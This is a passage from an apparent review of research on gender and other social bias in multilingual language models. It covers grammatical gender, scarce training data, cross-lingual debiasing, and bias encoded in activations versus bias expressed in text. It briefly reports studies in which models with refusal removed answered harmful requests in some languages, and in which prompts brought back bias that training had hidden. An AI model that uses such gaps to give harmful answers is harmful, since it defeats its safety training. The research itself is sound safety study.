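Spanish scores for gender stereotypes are higher than English ones, as a grammatical explanation predicts, but Spanish scores for race and religion are higher by about the same amount. In French, gender is the only one of the three categories whose score barely differs from the English one. A cause that affects stereotypes in general, such as English-centred safety training, fits these figures better than grammar does. However, small differences between the categories mean little because each was tested with a different set of material.

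*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much language matters for stereotype scores in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Language explains about 6 per cent of the variation in scores, and the combination of language and type of bias explains another 6 per cent. An effect of grammar that was the same in every model would have to be part of that 12 per cent. Model, language, type of bias and their combinations leave about 65 per cent of the variation unexplained.

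### Separating grammar from scarce data

Closely related languages can have nearly the same grammar but very different amounts of training text. Catalan has masculine and feminine nouns and agreement much like those of Spanish, but models have seen far less of it. Luxembourgish and German are a similar pair. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) includes all four languages in a test of several kinds of social bias. Every model tested gave its best or most stable results in English and Spanish, and models appeared more biased in the languages with less training text. If grammatical gender were the main cause, the results in Spanish should have been about as poor as those in Catalan.

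This seems to contradict EuroGEST, in which stereotypes were stronger in the languages that models handle best, but the two tests measure different things. EuroGEST compares the probabilities a model gives to prewritten sentences, and a model needs training text in a language to pick up its stereotypes. *Mind the Language Gap* scores a model's responses, which also depend on whether the model interprets the question correctly and has learned to avoid a biased answer. More training text in a language could therefore both strengthen a model's stereotypes and make it better at not expressing them.

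Weak general ability also has mixed effects. The smallest model in the study by Ouyang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, showed almost no tendency to give boys and girls different kinds of traits, which the researchers attribute to its limited vocabulary and generic plots, not to fairness. In Swahili, which has little training text, only about half of the stories from the three models were recognisably in Swahili. A low bias score is therefore poor evidence that a constraint works in a language the model barely writes.

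### Names in Persian

Bias also occurs in languages without grammatical gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses word vectors, which represent a word's meaning as a list of numbers, to examine the tendency for masculine words to be more abstract. This tendency was strongest in Dutch, Turkish and Persian, none of which has separate masculine and feminine noun classes.

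Persian pronouns don't distinguish men from women either, but names do. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to name people described only by an academic field, a profession, a favourite colour or a sport. They ran 96 prompts 100 times each in Persian, asking for a Persian name, and in English, asking for an English one.

In both languages, the models almost never gave women's names to engineers, plumbers or carpenters. Overall, they gave fewer women's names in Persian. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave none for engineering and business. Kalhor and Bahrak suggest that the models may be repeating Western stereotypes. They cite a UNESCO figure that women make up about 70 per cent of engineering and science graduates in Iran, so the Persian names don't simply reflect Iranian society.

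The abstract concludes that gender disparities are greater in Persian than in English in every area tested. The researchers' own index shows the opposite for three of the four models:

Skew = (1/N) Σ |2pᵢ − 1|

Here pᵢ is the share of women's names for item i, such as a profession, and N is the number of items. The index is 0 if every item has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every item has only one gender. It was higher in English for every model except Gemini.

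Both results can be true. Suppose a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman in English, but gives both jobs women's names 20 per cent of the time in Persian. Women's names then make up 20 per cent of the Persian answers and 50 per cent of the English ones, but the skew is only 0.6 in Persian, compared with 1 in English. The study supports the claim that Kalhor and Bahrak's models favoured men more in Persian, but not that they tied gender more rigidly to particular jobs or interests. Naming customs also differ. For example, English names taken from colours are mostly women's names, which could raise the share of women in the English answers about colours.

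### Personality ratings in Korean

Korean is a stronger test, because models have more Korean text to learn from. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested six models in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Each model played a hiring manager and rated a new hire, "Candidate A", on 100 statements from a standard personality questionnaire. The only information about the candidate was their sex. The researchers repeated the task 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex.

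They focused on emotionality, which covers traits such as anxiety and sentimentality, and expressed the gap between women and men as Cohen's d:

d = (mean for women − mean for men) / average standard deviation

The human figures come from an international survey in which people described themselves. The United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong represent the four languages.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
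|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Korean, Claude attributed a gap five times as large as the one Koreans report about themselves. Korean has no grammatical gender, so grammatical agreement can't be responsible. Other features of Korean don't force a model to exaggerate either, since HyperCLOVA X, built by a Korean company, scored well below the human figure in the same language.

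Claude's results fit the idea that safety training in English carries over poorly, but the other American models' results don't. GPT-5.2's gap was almost twice as large in English as in Korean, and Gemini's was also larger in English. GPT-5.2 still looks more exaggerated relative to people in Korean, at 2.3 times the human figure compared with 1.8 times in English, but only because the human figure in Korean is so low. A model can therefore look more or less biased in another language depending on whether researchers compare it with its own English answers or with local people.

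The comparison with people is also difficult because the standard deviation in the human data measures differences between people, while the one for a model measures variation between repeated runs. If a model rates women 0.2 points higher than men and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, d is 2. The same difference among people with a standard deviation of 0.6 would give a d of 0.33. Claude's high score may partly reflect very consistent answers. Choi and colleagues also caution that rating an unknown candidate and describing oneself are different tasks, and they treat the human figures only as a reference for effect size.

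Changing the language also changed which traits Claude treated as feminine. The researchers ranked the 16 statements about emotionality by the gap between women and men. Claude's English ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with its Japanese ranking, but only 0.26 with its Korean one. With so few statements the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that Claude's Korean stereotype was not just a stronger version of its English one. Choi and colleagues name three possible causes, none of which they can rule out: mostly English training text, safety training mostly in English, and the application of English-language stereotypes to every language.

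### Translating out of genderless languages

Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o* can each mean "he" or "she", so a translator working into English has to choose a pronoun. In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) collected 3,950 short sentences and tested translations from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each mentions a man and a woman, then refers to one of them with a genderless pronoun. One Turkish example means "Sally and Adam are rivals. He or she runs faster."

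When a stereotype could influence the choice, Google Translate wrote *he* in 75 per cent of cases and *she* in 19 per cent, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote *he* in 60 per cent and *she* in 22 per cent. In sentences about leadership, Google Translate used *he* almost six times as often as *she*, and GPT-4 more than four times. A few gendered pronouns are therefore enough to reveal a strong masculine default.

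Weak ability can't explain why GPT-4 prefers the masculine when it has no cue. In sentences where the context identifies the person, as when one of two people is a nurse and the pronoun refers to the one who works at a hospital, GPT-4 chose the right pronoun 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for Google Translate. TowerPlus showed the same pattern in translations out of English, following cues well but preferring the masculine without them. Ability did matter for some older systems, such as NLLB-1.3B, which left out part of the text in about a third of the sentences that required reasoning.

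The overall accuracy figures are too low, because Zahraei and Emami accept only *one* as the neutral answer, as in "One runs faster". They count *they* as wrong because it could refer to both people. But counting every *they* as correct would still not make GPT-4 accurate, because it used *they* in only 13 per cent of the sentences where a stereotype could interfere.

The researchers also trained mBART-50, a smaller translation model, on examples of the task. The original model had used a neutral pronoun in under 1 per cent of the test sentences open to stereotyping. After training on Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, it did so in 93 per cent, and after training on Indonesian alone, in 85 per cent across all six languages. Its general translation quality fell slightly with training. The original model therefore rarely produced neutral translations because it hadn't learned to, not because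 English grammar prevented them.

### Basque in both directions

The Basque benchmarks vary the grammar of the output while using many of the same systems. One contains 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations, for translation into Spanish and French. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* compares the results with employment figures for the Basque Country, where 96.5 per cent of housekeepers are women. Across the systems, translations into both languages used the masculine for housekeepers more than twenty times as often as those figures would predict. The pattern was the same for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, who are also mostly women. Differences in employment therefore can't explain why the systems default to the masculine for these occupations.

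The other benchmark tests translation in the opposite direction, into Basque. It contains masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compares how well the systems translate each version. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. Among the few clear ones, one Basque service did better on masculine Spanish sentences and NLLB did better on feminine English ones.

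Translation from Basque into Spanish shows a strong masculine preference, while translation into Basque shows almost no gender effect. The scarcity of Basque text alone doesn't predict this difference, since it affects both directions. The grammar of the output does, because Spanish has to mark the housekeeper's gender and Basque doesn't. But the benchmark for Spanish output counts masculine forms, while the one for Basque output compares translation quality, which would not reveal whether a system had associated the Basque word with a man. Grammar may therefore determine whether the bias is visible without causing it.

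More training in Basque changed the gender choices. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 with further training in Basque. In translations into Spanish, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's use of feminine forms was 0.22 for the largest Llama tested and 0.41 for the Latxa model of the same size. Basque and Spanish grammar were the same for both models, so the improvement must come from training. The model is still guessing each person's gender, so a higher correlation doesn't by itself make the translations fair.

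### What remains confounded

Grammatical gender contributes to biased output, but bias can be strong in languages without it, and a model isn't always more biased in a gendered language than in English. None of the four rival explanations accounts for all the results either. Scarce training text doesn't explain why Claude did worse in Korean while GPT-5.2 did better, and English-centred safety training doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 did worst in English.

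It is hard to draw a firmer conclusion because languages differ in several ways at once. Persian differs from English in its grammar, the amount of training text, the society that speaks it, and probably the amount of safety training. Companies rarely publish how much safety training they do in each language, so researchers usually have to infer it from the results they want to explain. The tests also differ, and images, names, pronouns and personality ratings can each reveal a different part of a model's bias.

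Most of these studies also measure bias without applying a constraint. They help explain why a model starts out more biased in one language, but a strong initial bias might be easy to remove and a weak one stubborn. To find out whether grammar makes a constraint fail, researchers would need to apply the same constraint to the same model in languages that combine the two factors differently. Spanish has grammatical gender and plentiful text, Catalan has gender and less text, Korean has no gender and plentiful text, and Basque has neither gender nor much text. If R is the share of bias that the constraint removes in each language, then

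Cost of grammatical gender = [(R_Korean − R_Spanish) + (R_Basque − R_Catalan)] / 2

Cost of scarce text = [(R_Spanish − R_Catalan) + (R_Korean − R_Basque)] / 2

Spanish, Catalan and Basque would be especially informative because many of their speakers live in the same country, which reduces differences in social stereotypes. A comparison with Korean would still involve a different society, and the researchers would need tests written by native speakers of each language. The Microsoft study can't separate these effects because its guardrails differed between languages.

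## Whether debiasing by training carries over to other languages

Debiasing a model by training it on English data changes weights that the model uses in every language. If the effects of that training also weaken in Spanish, then an English constraint's failure in Spanish is not evidence that the constraint affected only wording, or that training would have worked better.

### Swapping "he" and "she" in the training text

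The most studied way of debiasing by training is counterfactual data augmentation. A program goes through ordinary text, copies each sentence that contains a gendered word from a list, and swaps that word for its counterpart in the copy. "The doctor went to his home" is copied as "The doctor went to her home", and the model trains on both. If doctors appeared with *his* nine times out of ten in the original text, they appear with each pronoun equally often in the augmented text, so the model should learn a weaker association between the job and men. Vashishtha and colleagues used a list of 193 word pairs, including *he* and *she* and *actor* and *actress*.

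Swapping gendered pronouns is easy in English because the rest of the sentence can stay as it is. The Spanish *El doctor volvió a su casa* has no pronoun to swap, since *su* means both "his" and "her". The program has to change the noun *doctor* to *doctora* instead, and if it doesn't also change the article, it produces the ungrammatical *El doctora*. A model trained on many such sentences may learn to make the same error.

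*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), by Zmigrod and colleagues, describes this problem in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes their solution. A program analyses a sentence's grammar, changes the gendered noun, works out which other words must now change gender, and puts those words into the right form. In four languages, this reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of about 2.5 without making the text less grammatical. But the method needs good grammatical software for each language, and many later studies went back to simple swaps.

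### The first tests across languages

In 2023, Vashishtha and colleagues avoided the agreement problem by swapping words in English before translating. They selected 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences with keywords related to India, added pairs of Indian names to the word list, made the swaps, and machine-translated the results into six Indian languages. They then trained the same small models on which self-debiasing had failed. The table gives the models' DisCo scores, where 0 means no bias and 1 means complete bias.

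| Augmented text used for training | XLM-R, English | XLM-R, Hindi | XLM-R, six Indian languages | IndicBERT, six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The language of the test | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The language of the test and English | – | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

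Debiasing XLM-R with English text lowered its bias score by 0.17 in English, but by only 0.04 on average in the Indian languages and not at all in Hindi. Hindi's gendered verbs don't seem to explain this, because the score fell by 0.09 in Punjabi, which also has grammatical gender, and by 0.05 in Bengali, which doesn't. Training on text in several related languages helped far more than training on English text, even though all of it was machine-translated.

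Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) report a more hopeful result in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*: debiasing did carry over to other languages. They debiased mBERT using English, French, German or Dutch text and tested it in all four languages on CrowS-Pairs, the set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped. They found that the best method reduced bias by 13 per cent on average.

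That method, SentenceDebias, finds a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to gender, race or religion and removes it while the model runs, so it involves no training. Augmentation did much worse, increasing bias by 0.16 per cent on average. When the swapped text was English, mBERT's distance from the ideal score of 50 rose from 6.11 to 13.43 in English. It also rose in French and German, and fell only slightly in Dutch, from 17.66 to 16.84. Another kind of training, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network so that the model relies less on any single association. It reduced bias by 10 per cent on average, but did poorly when the training text was English.

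Reusens and colleagues think grammatical gender in French and German may have affected their results. But debiasing in French worked worst for three of the four test languages, while debiasing in German worked best for two, so grammatical gender doesn't separate good training languages from bad ones.

The test was also small, with 40 sentence pairs per sample, so one pair changes a sample's score by 2.5 points. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, used the same samples and calculated that a score must be more than 12.5 points from 50 to be statistically significant. Before debiasing, only the Dutch score was that far from 50. Averaging over samples makes the figures somewhat steadier, but changes of one or two points still mean little.

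### The warning of December 2024

Both of those studies used small models that fill in blanks. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested models that generate text, and also checked whether the models still wrote well. They started with seven models and kept the four that most reliably replied in the language of the prompt: Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

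All the debiasing data was in English. One dataset, Panda, has about 95,000 augmented sentences, and the models simply trained on them. Another has 1,100 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The models trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

Training on Panda reduced bias outside English on almost every test. DPO reduced it consistently only in the two Aya models, and worked better in English than in other languages. But wherever debiasing carried over, the models got worse at something else. After training on Panda, they answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly, varied their wording less, and more often replied in the wrong language. After DPO, the Aya models wrote less fluently. In a parallel experiment on toxic language, Llama 3.1's continuation of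 a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was no longer in German either.

Such losses make the bias scores harder to trust. A model that had lost its ability to process Spanish would choose between the two sentences of a CrowS-Pairs item at random and score 50, the same as a perfectly fair model. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore reflect lost language ability instead of reduced bias.

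Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked for features of a language that predict how well debiasing carries over. Similarity to English in family, geography or syntax had no significant effect. Toxicity fell more in languages with more text on the web, except in the Aya models. They found no comparable pattern for bias, but they had CrowS-Pairs data for only eight languages besides English. They tested overall similarity, not grammatical gender by itself, so their result is only weak evidence against a grammatical explanation.

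The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Reusens and colleagues got their good result with a method that doesn't change the model's weights. They tested it in four closely related European languages and averaged their results across gender, race and religion. Vashishtha and colleagues measured only gender bias, in languages for which the models had much less training text. Neither study checked whether the debiased models could still write.

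### English debiasing in 2025

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) applied three of the same methods to XLM-R using only English Wikipedia text, then tested it in languages less like English. They measured the difference between the model's probabilities for the two sentences in each pair. The table shows how much that difference shrank, averaged over gender, race, nationality and religion.

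| Language | Augmentation | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

Augmentation was 30 to 50 per cent as effective in the other languages as in English. It helped most in Russian, although Russian is the only one of the four with masculine and feminine nouns. SentenceDebias worked at least as well in the other languages as in English, and best in Chinese and Thai. Zhou and Lu suggest that the model represents bias in much the same way in every language, so a direction found in English can be used for all of them. They tested the debiasing methods on one small model, with test sentences from Google Translate.

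The same method hardly carried over in a larger model, Aya Expanse. When Peng and colleagues applied SentenceDebias to it with English data, average bias fell from 16.94 to 16.11 in French and rose from 11.39 to 11.67 in German. They attribute this to how the model represents sentences. When they plotted 100 sentences in four languages, the points clustered by language rather than meaning, so a direction found among the English sentences might not fit the French ones.

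Peng and colleagues' solution was to build a shared space for the four languages first. They trained a small network on 152,938 sentences from TED talks available in all four. The network compresses the model's representation of a sentence to 128 numbers, then must use them to reconstruct the representation of that sentence in the same language or another one. As a result, sentences with the same meaning end up close together. They then removed the bias direction in this space, again using only English data. They also tried INLP, a related method that removes several directions in turn. The figures are distances from the ideal score of 50.

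| Language | Unchanged | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, shared space | INLP, original space | INLP, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 11.39 | 10.00 | 13.61 | 7.50 |
| French | 16.94 | 16.11 | 9.44 | 15.28 | 10.56 |
| German | 11.39 | 11.67 | 6.94 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.11 | 7.78 | 16.67 | 5.83 |

In the shared space, English data reduced bias by 38 to 64 per cent in the other three languages. These are large reductions, and French and German benefited despite having grammatical gender. However, compressing a sentence into 128 numbers must lose some information, and CrowS-Pairs can't distinguish a fairer model from one whose predictions have all become less certain. The method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is closer to a correction applied at every use than to a lasting change.

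### Using the method in Maltese

A debiasing method can also carry over in the sense that it works when repeated in another language. Bartl and colleagues trained BERT on gender-swapped text in 2020. Galea and Borg (2025) report in *From Measurement to Mitigation* that this worked in English but less well in German, because of German's more complex word forms.

Galea and Borg then tried four methods in Maltese, which has little training text and marks gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs. Their program used a translated list of 193 word pairs to change 17.4 per cent of the sentences in a collection of 411,000. In a sample of 200 changed sentences, 25.5 per cent had grammatical errors because the program swapped a noun without adjusting its verb or adjective. At that rate, the model trained on about 18,000 faulty sentences, too many to correct by hand.

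Augmentation was nevertheless the most effective of the four methods. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score of BERTu, a Maltese model, from 55.40 to 49.19, and also reduced bias on a test of sentence representations. GuiDebias, a training method, had lowered English BERT's score from 60.50 to 53.08. But it left BERTu's score almost unchanged at 55.46 with hand-checked Maltese data, and raised it to 57.84 with machine-translated data.

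The bias scores improved despite the faulty sentences. But neither test measures whether the model now accepts mismatched nouns and verbs, and Galea and Borg acknowledge that they couldn't fully determine the effect on the model. A reader can see the mistake when an output filter writes *El nuevo abogada*, but training on such sentences could build the same mistake into the model's weights, where it is harder to notice.

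### Editing stereotypes out of the weights

Gendered languages pose another problem for training. Debiasing must remove a model's association of doctors with men but keep its association of queens with women, or the model will translate "the queen" with masculine forms. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) introduces 2DAMA, a method designed to remove stereotypes while keeping factual gender. It calculates new weights directly instead of training on large amounts of text.

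The researchers first feed the model stereotyped prompts, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and record the activity inside its upper-middle layers. They do the same with prompts that state a gender, such as "The king laughed because". For each layer, they then look for new weights P that solve

minimise E‖PU − V‖² subject to Cov(PU, Z) = 0

Here U is the layer's input, V is the output it should produce, and Z is the stereotype signal. The first part changes the layer's behaviour as little as possible, and the condition removes any linear relation between the layer's output and the stereotype signal. A further step preserves directions that carry a lot of information about factual gender.

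The method only partly separates stereotypes from factual gender. In the twelve layers it edited in Llama 2 13B, it removed about 99 per cent of the stereotype signal, but also between 54 and 69 per cent of the factual gender signal. The influence of stereotypes on the choice between *he* and *she* fell by half, and the influence of factual gender fell by about a third.

For translation, Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, an existing 13-billion-parameter model built from Llama 2. They made some edits with German prompts, which ask for a translation of "The [job] is there", so the next word must be *der* or *die*. They also made edits with Czech and with English prompts, and tested each edited model on WinoMT in three languages. Each cell below gives two gaps in F1, the first between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict it, and the second between sentences about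 men and those about women.

| Prompts used for the edit | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 / 6.2 | 17.2 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 32.0 |

Editing the model with English prompts barely reduced the stereotype gap in German. Editing it with German prompts reduced the gap considerably in Czech and Russian, which suggests that the model shares some stereotypes between gendered languages. But the model continues a story in the English prompts and translates in the German ones, so the task may matter as much as the language. The German result is also uncertain, since the paper gives the gap after the German edit as both 14.4 and 22.6.

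The German edit made Czech translations less stereotyped but widened the gap between men and women from 2.1 to 21.6 points. A developer who checked only stereotypes would conclude that the debiasing had transferred successfully. When a Czech edit preserved more of the factual signal, the gap between men and women fell from 14.6 to 7.2 points, but the stereotype gap rose from 18.0 to 22.4. All the edits slightly reduced translation quality.

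### Training a model to write inclusive Polish

The largest improvement in a gendered language came from training in that language. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) wanted models to rewrite Polish texts that use masculine forms for everyone. A model might have to add *prawniczka* (a female lawyer) beside the masculine *prawnik* and adjust the verbs and adjectives. It should not change *komitet* ("committee"), which is masculine but doesn't refer to a person, or *rodzic* ("parent"), which is masculine but covers mothers too.

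Human annotators produced 23,532 training examples by rewriting texts ranging from laws to news. The researchers froze each model's original weights and trained a small set of added ones. They scored each model by comparing the words it introduced with those the annotators introduced. The table shows the results for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, as percentages.

| Version of Bielik-11B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
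|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple request | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Untrained, with guidelines in Polish | 1.6 | 10.5 | 2.7 |
| Untrained, with guidelines in English | 1.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| Trained, simple request | 72.7 | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Trained with guidelines in Polish | 32.1 | 57.6 | 41.2 |

This directly compares a written instruction with a change to the weights, and training did much better. F1 exaggerates the difference, however. With English guidelines, the untrained model learned to make some of the required changes (15 per cent), but it also made so many unrequested changes that its precision was close to zero.

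The trained model lost less than one percentage point on a general Polish exam. Translating from English into inclusive Polish was harder. Measured against translations written by people, the trained versions scored at most 34 BLEU points, while the untrained model scored 43 when given examples and English guidelines, though BLEU doesn't measure inclusiveness.

Wróblewska and Żuk trained and tested in Polish, so nobody knows whether the new behaviour would appear in Czech, which has similar grammar. Their results show that a model can learn wording that depends heavily on agreement when its training examples contain that wording. English examples could not contain it, because English has no equivalent for most such wording.

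### Refusals in twelve languages

Refusing a harmful request involves no gender agreement, so if trained refusals also carry over badly to other languages, grammatical gender is not needed to explain why trained fairness does. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in twelve European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used DPO to retrain two versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the tendency to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer.

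| Model and test language | Before training | English training | Training in six major languages | Training in all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, average | 67.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 70B, Spanish | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 70B, Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 8B, average | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

English training removed most of the larger model's harmful answers, and its effect transferred much better than in the bias studies. Llama's developers had already trained the model to refuse such requests, so the new training may partly have restored that behaviour. The model still answered one in five harmful requests in Slovenian. Spanish and Slovenian both have grammatical gender, so that isn't why their results differ.

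The version trained in all twelve languages had twelve times as many examples as the English one, which could explain some of its advantage. The number of examples can't easily explain all of it, because training in six major languages used six times as many as English alone, yet 11 per cent of the Slovenian requests still succeeded.

In the smaller model, English training appears to have worked better than training in all twelve languages. But it often made the model reply in the wrong language, and the share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Neplenbroek and colleagues had found the same problem. Training on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data, also showed that transfer depends on direction. After English training, 6 per cent of Latvian requests succeeded, while after Latvian training, 35 per cent of English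 requests did.

### Training and output rules on the same models

Few researchers have tested both debiasing by training and debiasing during text generation on the same models. Vashishtha and colleagues did, and data augmentation, the training method, worked better than self-debiasing, which is applied during generation. But self-debiasing had already failed in English, so it had no benefit to carry over to other languages.

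Liang and colleagues compared the two methods in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The table gives gender bias on their translated CrowS-Pairs, averaged over the four languages, as the distance from 50.

| Remedy | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.71 | 6.96 |
| Augmentation, single-language version | 9.97 | 3.20 |
| Self-debiasing, original version | 5.81 | 3.85 |
| Augmentation, multilingual version | 4.85 | 4.73 |
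| Self-debiasing, translated prompts | 2.64 | 4.59 |

In their basic versions, training and the output rule both reduced bias in XLM-R and increased it in mBERT. The most extreme results came from augmentation in Spanish, where bias rose from 4.26 to 22.81 in mBERT and fell from 8.60 to 0.26 in XLM-R. Ungrammatical swaps may have contributed to the increase, but they can't explain why the two models' results differed so much. Liang and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

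When adapted to each language, the output rule worked better than multilingual training in mBERT and about as well in XLM-R. The Microsoft guardrails, also adapted to each language, reduced gender assumptions without changing the model's weights, though on a different measure. On these results, a remedy's failure in Spanish does not indicate whether it changed the model's weights or only its output.

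## Bias inside the model after the output has been corrected

Two models can get the same score on a test of their output even if one no longer associates nurses with women and the other still does but its text no longer shows it. Researchers therefore distinguish expressed bias, which they measure in a model's text, from encoded bias, which they measure in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

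### Finding a gender direction

At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. To find out where gender appears in that space, they give the model pairs of texts that differ only in gender, such as *he* and *she*, and record the list h for each. They then average the differences:

v = average of [h(feminine text) − h(masculine text)], rescaled to length 1

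The result, v, is a gender direction. Next, they give the model a sentence without any gender cue, such as "My friend is a nurse", and project it onto this direction:

s = h · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose each list has two numbers, where v is (0.6, 0.8), the nurse sentence is (2, 1) and the same sentence about an electrician is (−1, −0.5). The nurse sentence scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, on the feminine side, and the electrician sentence scores −1, on the masculine side.

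Jobs will differ somewhat along any direction, so these scores need a baseline. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 random directions for each layer and set of sentences. It counts an association as encoded only if the jobs are more spread out along the gender direction than along nearly all the random ones.

The method assumes that a single line can represent gender. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) also assumes this but acknowledges that some notions of gender have several dimensions. The assumption is harder to defend in a gendered language because nouns for things have a gender too.

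An encoded association is also not always a fault. A model has to encode the fact that most electricians are men to answer a question about employment. The association becomes a bias when the model uses it to assign a gender to somebody's friend who is an electrician.

### Expressed and encoded bias before and after training

Bouchouchi and colleagues measured both kinds of bias with the same English sentences. Earlier studies had found only weak links between the two, possibly because they used different material for each. The sentences paired six neutral subjects, such as "someone I know", with 14 professions and 16 sports. Months, languages, diseases and colours were the controls because they should have little to do with gender.

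Three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights continued each sentence ten times, which gave 60 continuations per profession. A larger model labelled each one feminine, masculine or neutral. The expressed bias for a profession is

b = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

where F, M and N are the numbers of feminine, masculine and neutral continuations. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 scored −0.90 for "electrician", which is what 55 masculine, one feminine and four neutral continuations would give.

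The researchers then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples adapted from existing bias tests and datasets. The score for "electrician" moved to −0.17, and most continuations became neutral. General knowledge and the ability to follow instructions hardly changed. Expressed bias also fell in the other two models, though less in Mistral.

Encoded bias also fell, but only slightly. After training, professions and sports were still more spread out along the gender direction than along the random ones, while the controls were not. The professions with the most feminine activations were also still largely those that the original model had most often made feminine in its text. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that the training mainly controlled whether the model expressed the associations. They also found that suitable prompts could bring the expressed bias back.

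A correlation between activations and text doesn't show that the model uses the gender direction when it writes. To test this, the researchers removed the direction from every layer as the original model worked:

new h = h − (h · v) v

In the two-number example, this reduces the score of both sentences to zero. In Llama, it reduced the gap between professions from 0.44 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as the training had. The encoded associations therefore contribute to biased text.

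The training also helped less in some tasks than others. When Llama wrote short reading texts for people learning English, its expressed bias fell from 0.28 to 0.08. In one example, the original model introduced a librarian named Emily, while the trained model described librarians in general and called them *they*. In bedtime stories, training did not reduce the bias. The heroine of a story about a nurse was called Luna before training and Emma afterwards. Stories usually need a named character, which may make it harder to avoid specifying the character's gender, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

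This is strong evidence that a change to the weights can work much like a rule for the output, at least for this kind of training in small models. All the prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true in other languages. Bouchouchi and colleagues expect neutral prompts to be hard to write in French or Spanish. In Spanish, "My friend is a nurse" would have to be *Mi amigo es enfermero* or *Mi amiga es enfermera*, so the activations would reflect the gender in the prompt. *Alguien que conozco trabaja en enfermería*, "Someone I know works in nursing", avoids the problem, but a test would need such a wording for every profession.

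Their summary measure would also miss much of what goes wrong in Spanish. It is the average over professions of

|b − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where μ is the mean of b for all professions. If a model made every profession masculine, each b would be −1 and so would μ, and the result would be zero. The researchers subtract the mean on purpose, to separate stereotypes from a general lean toward one gender. But a masculine default is such a lean, so a Spanish version of the study would have to report μ as well.

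### Switching off the parts that read "she"

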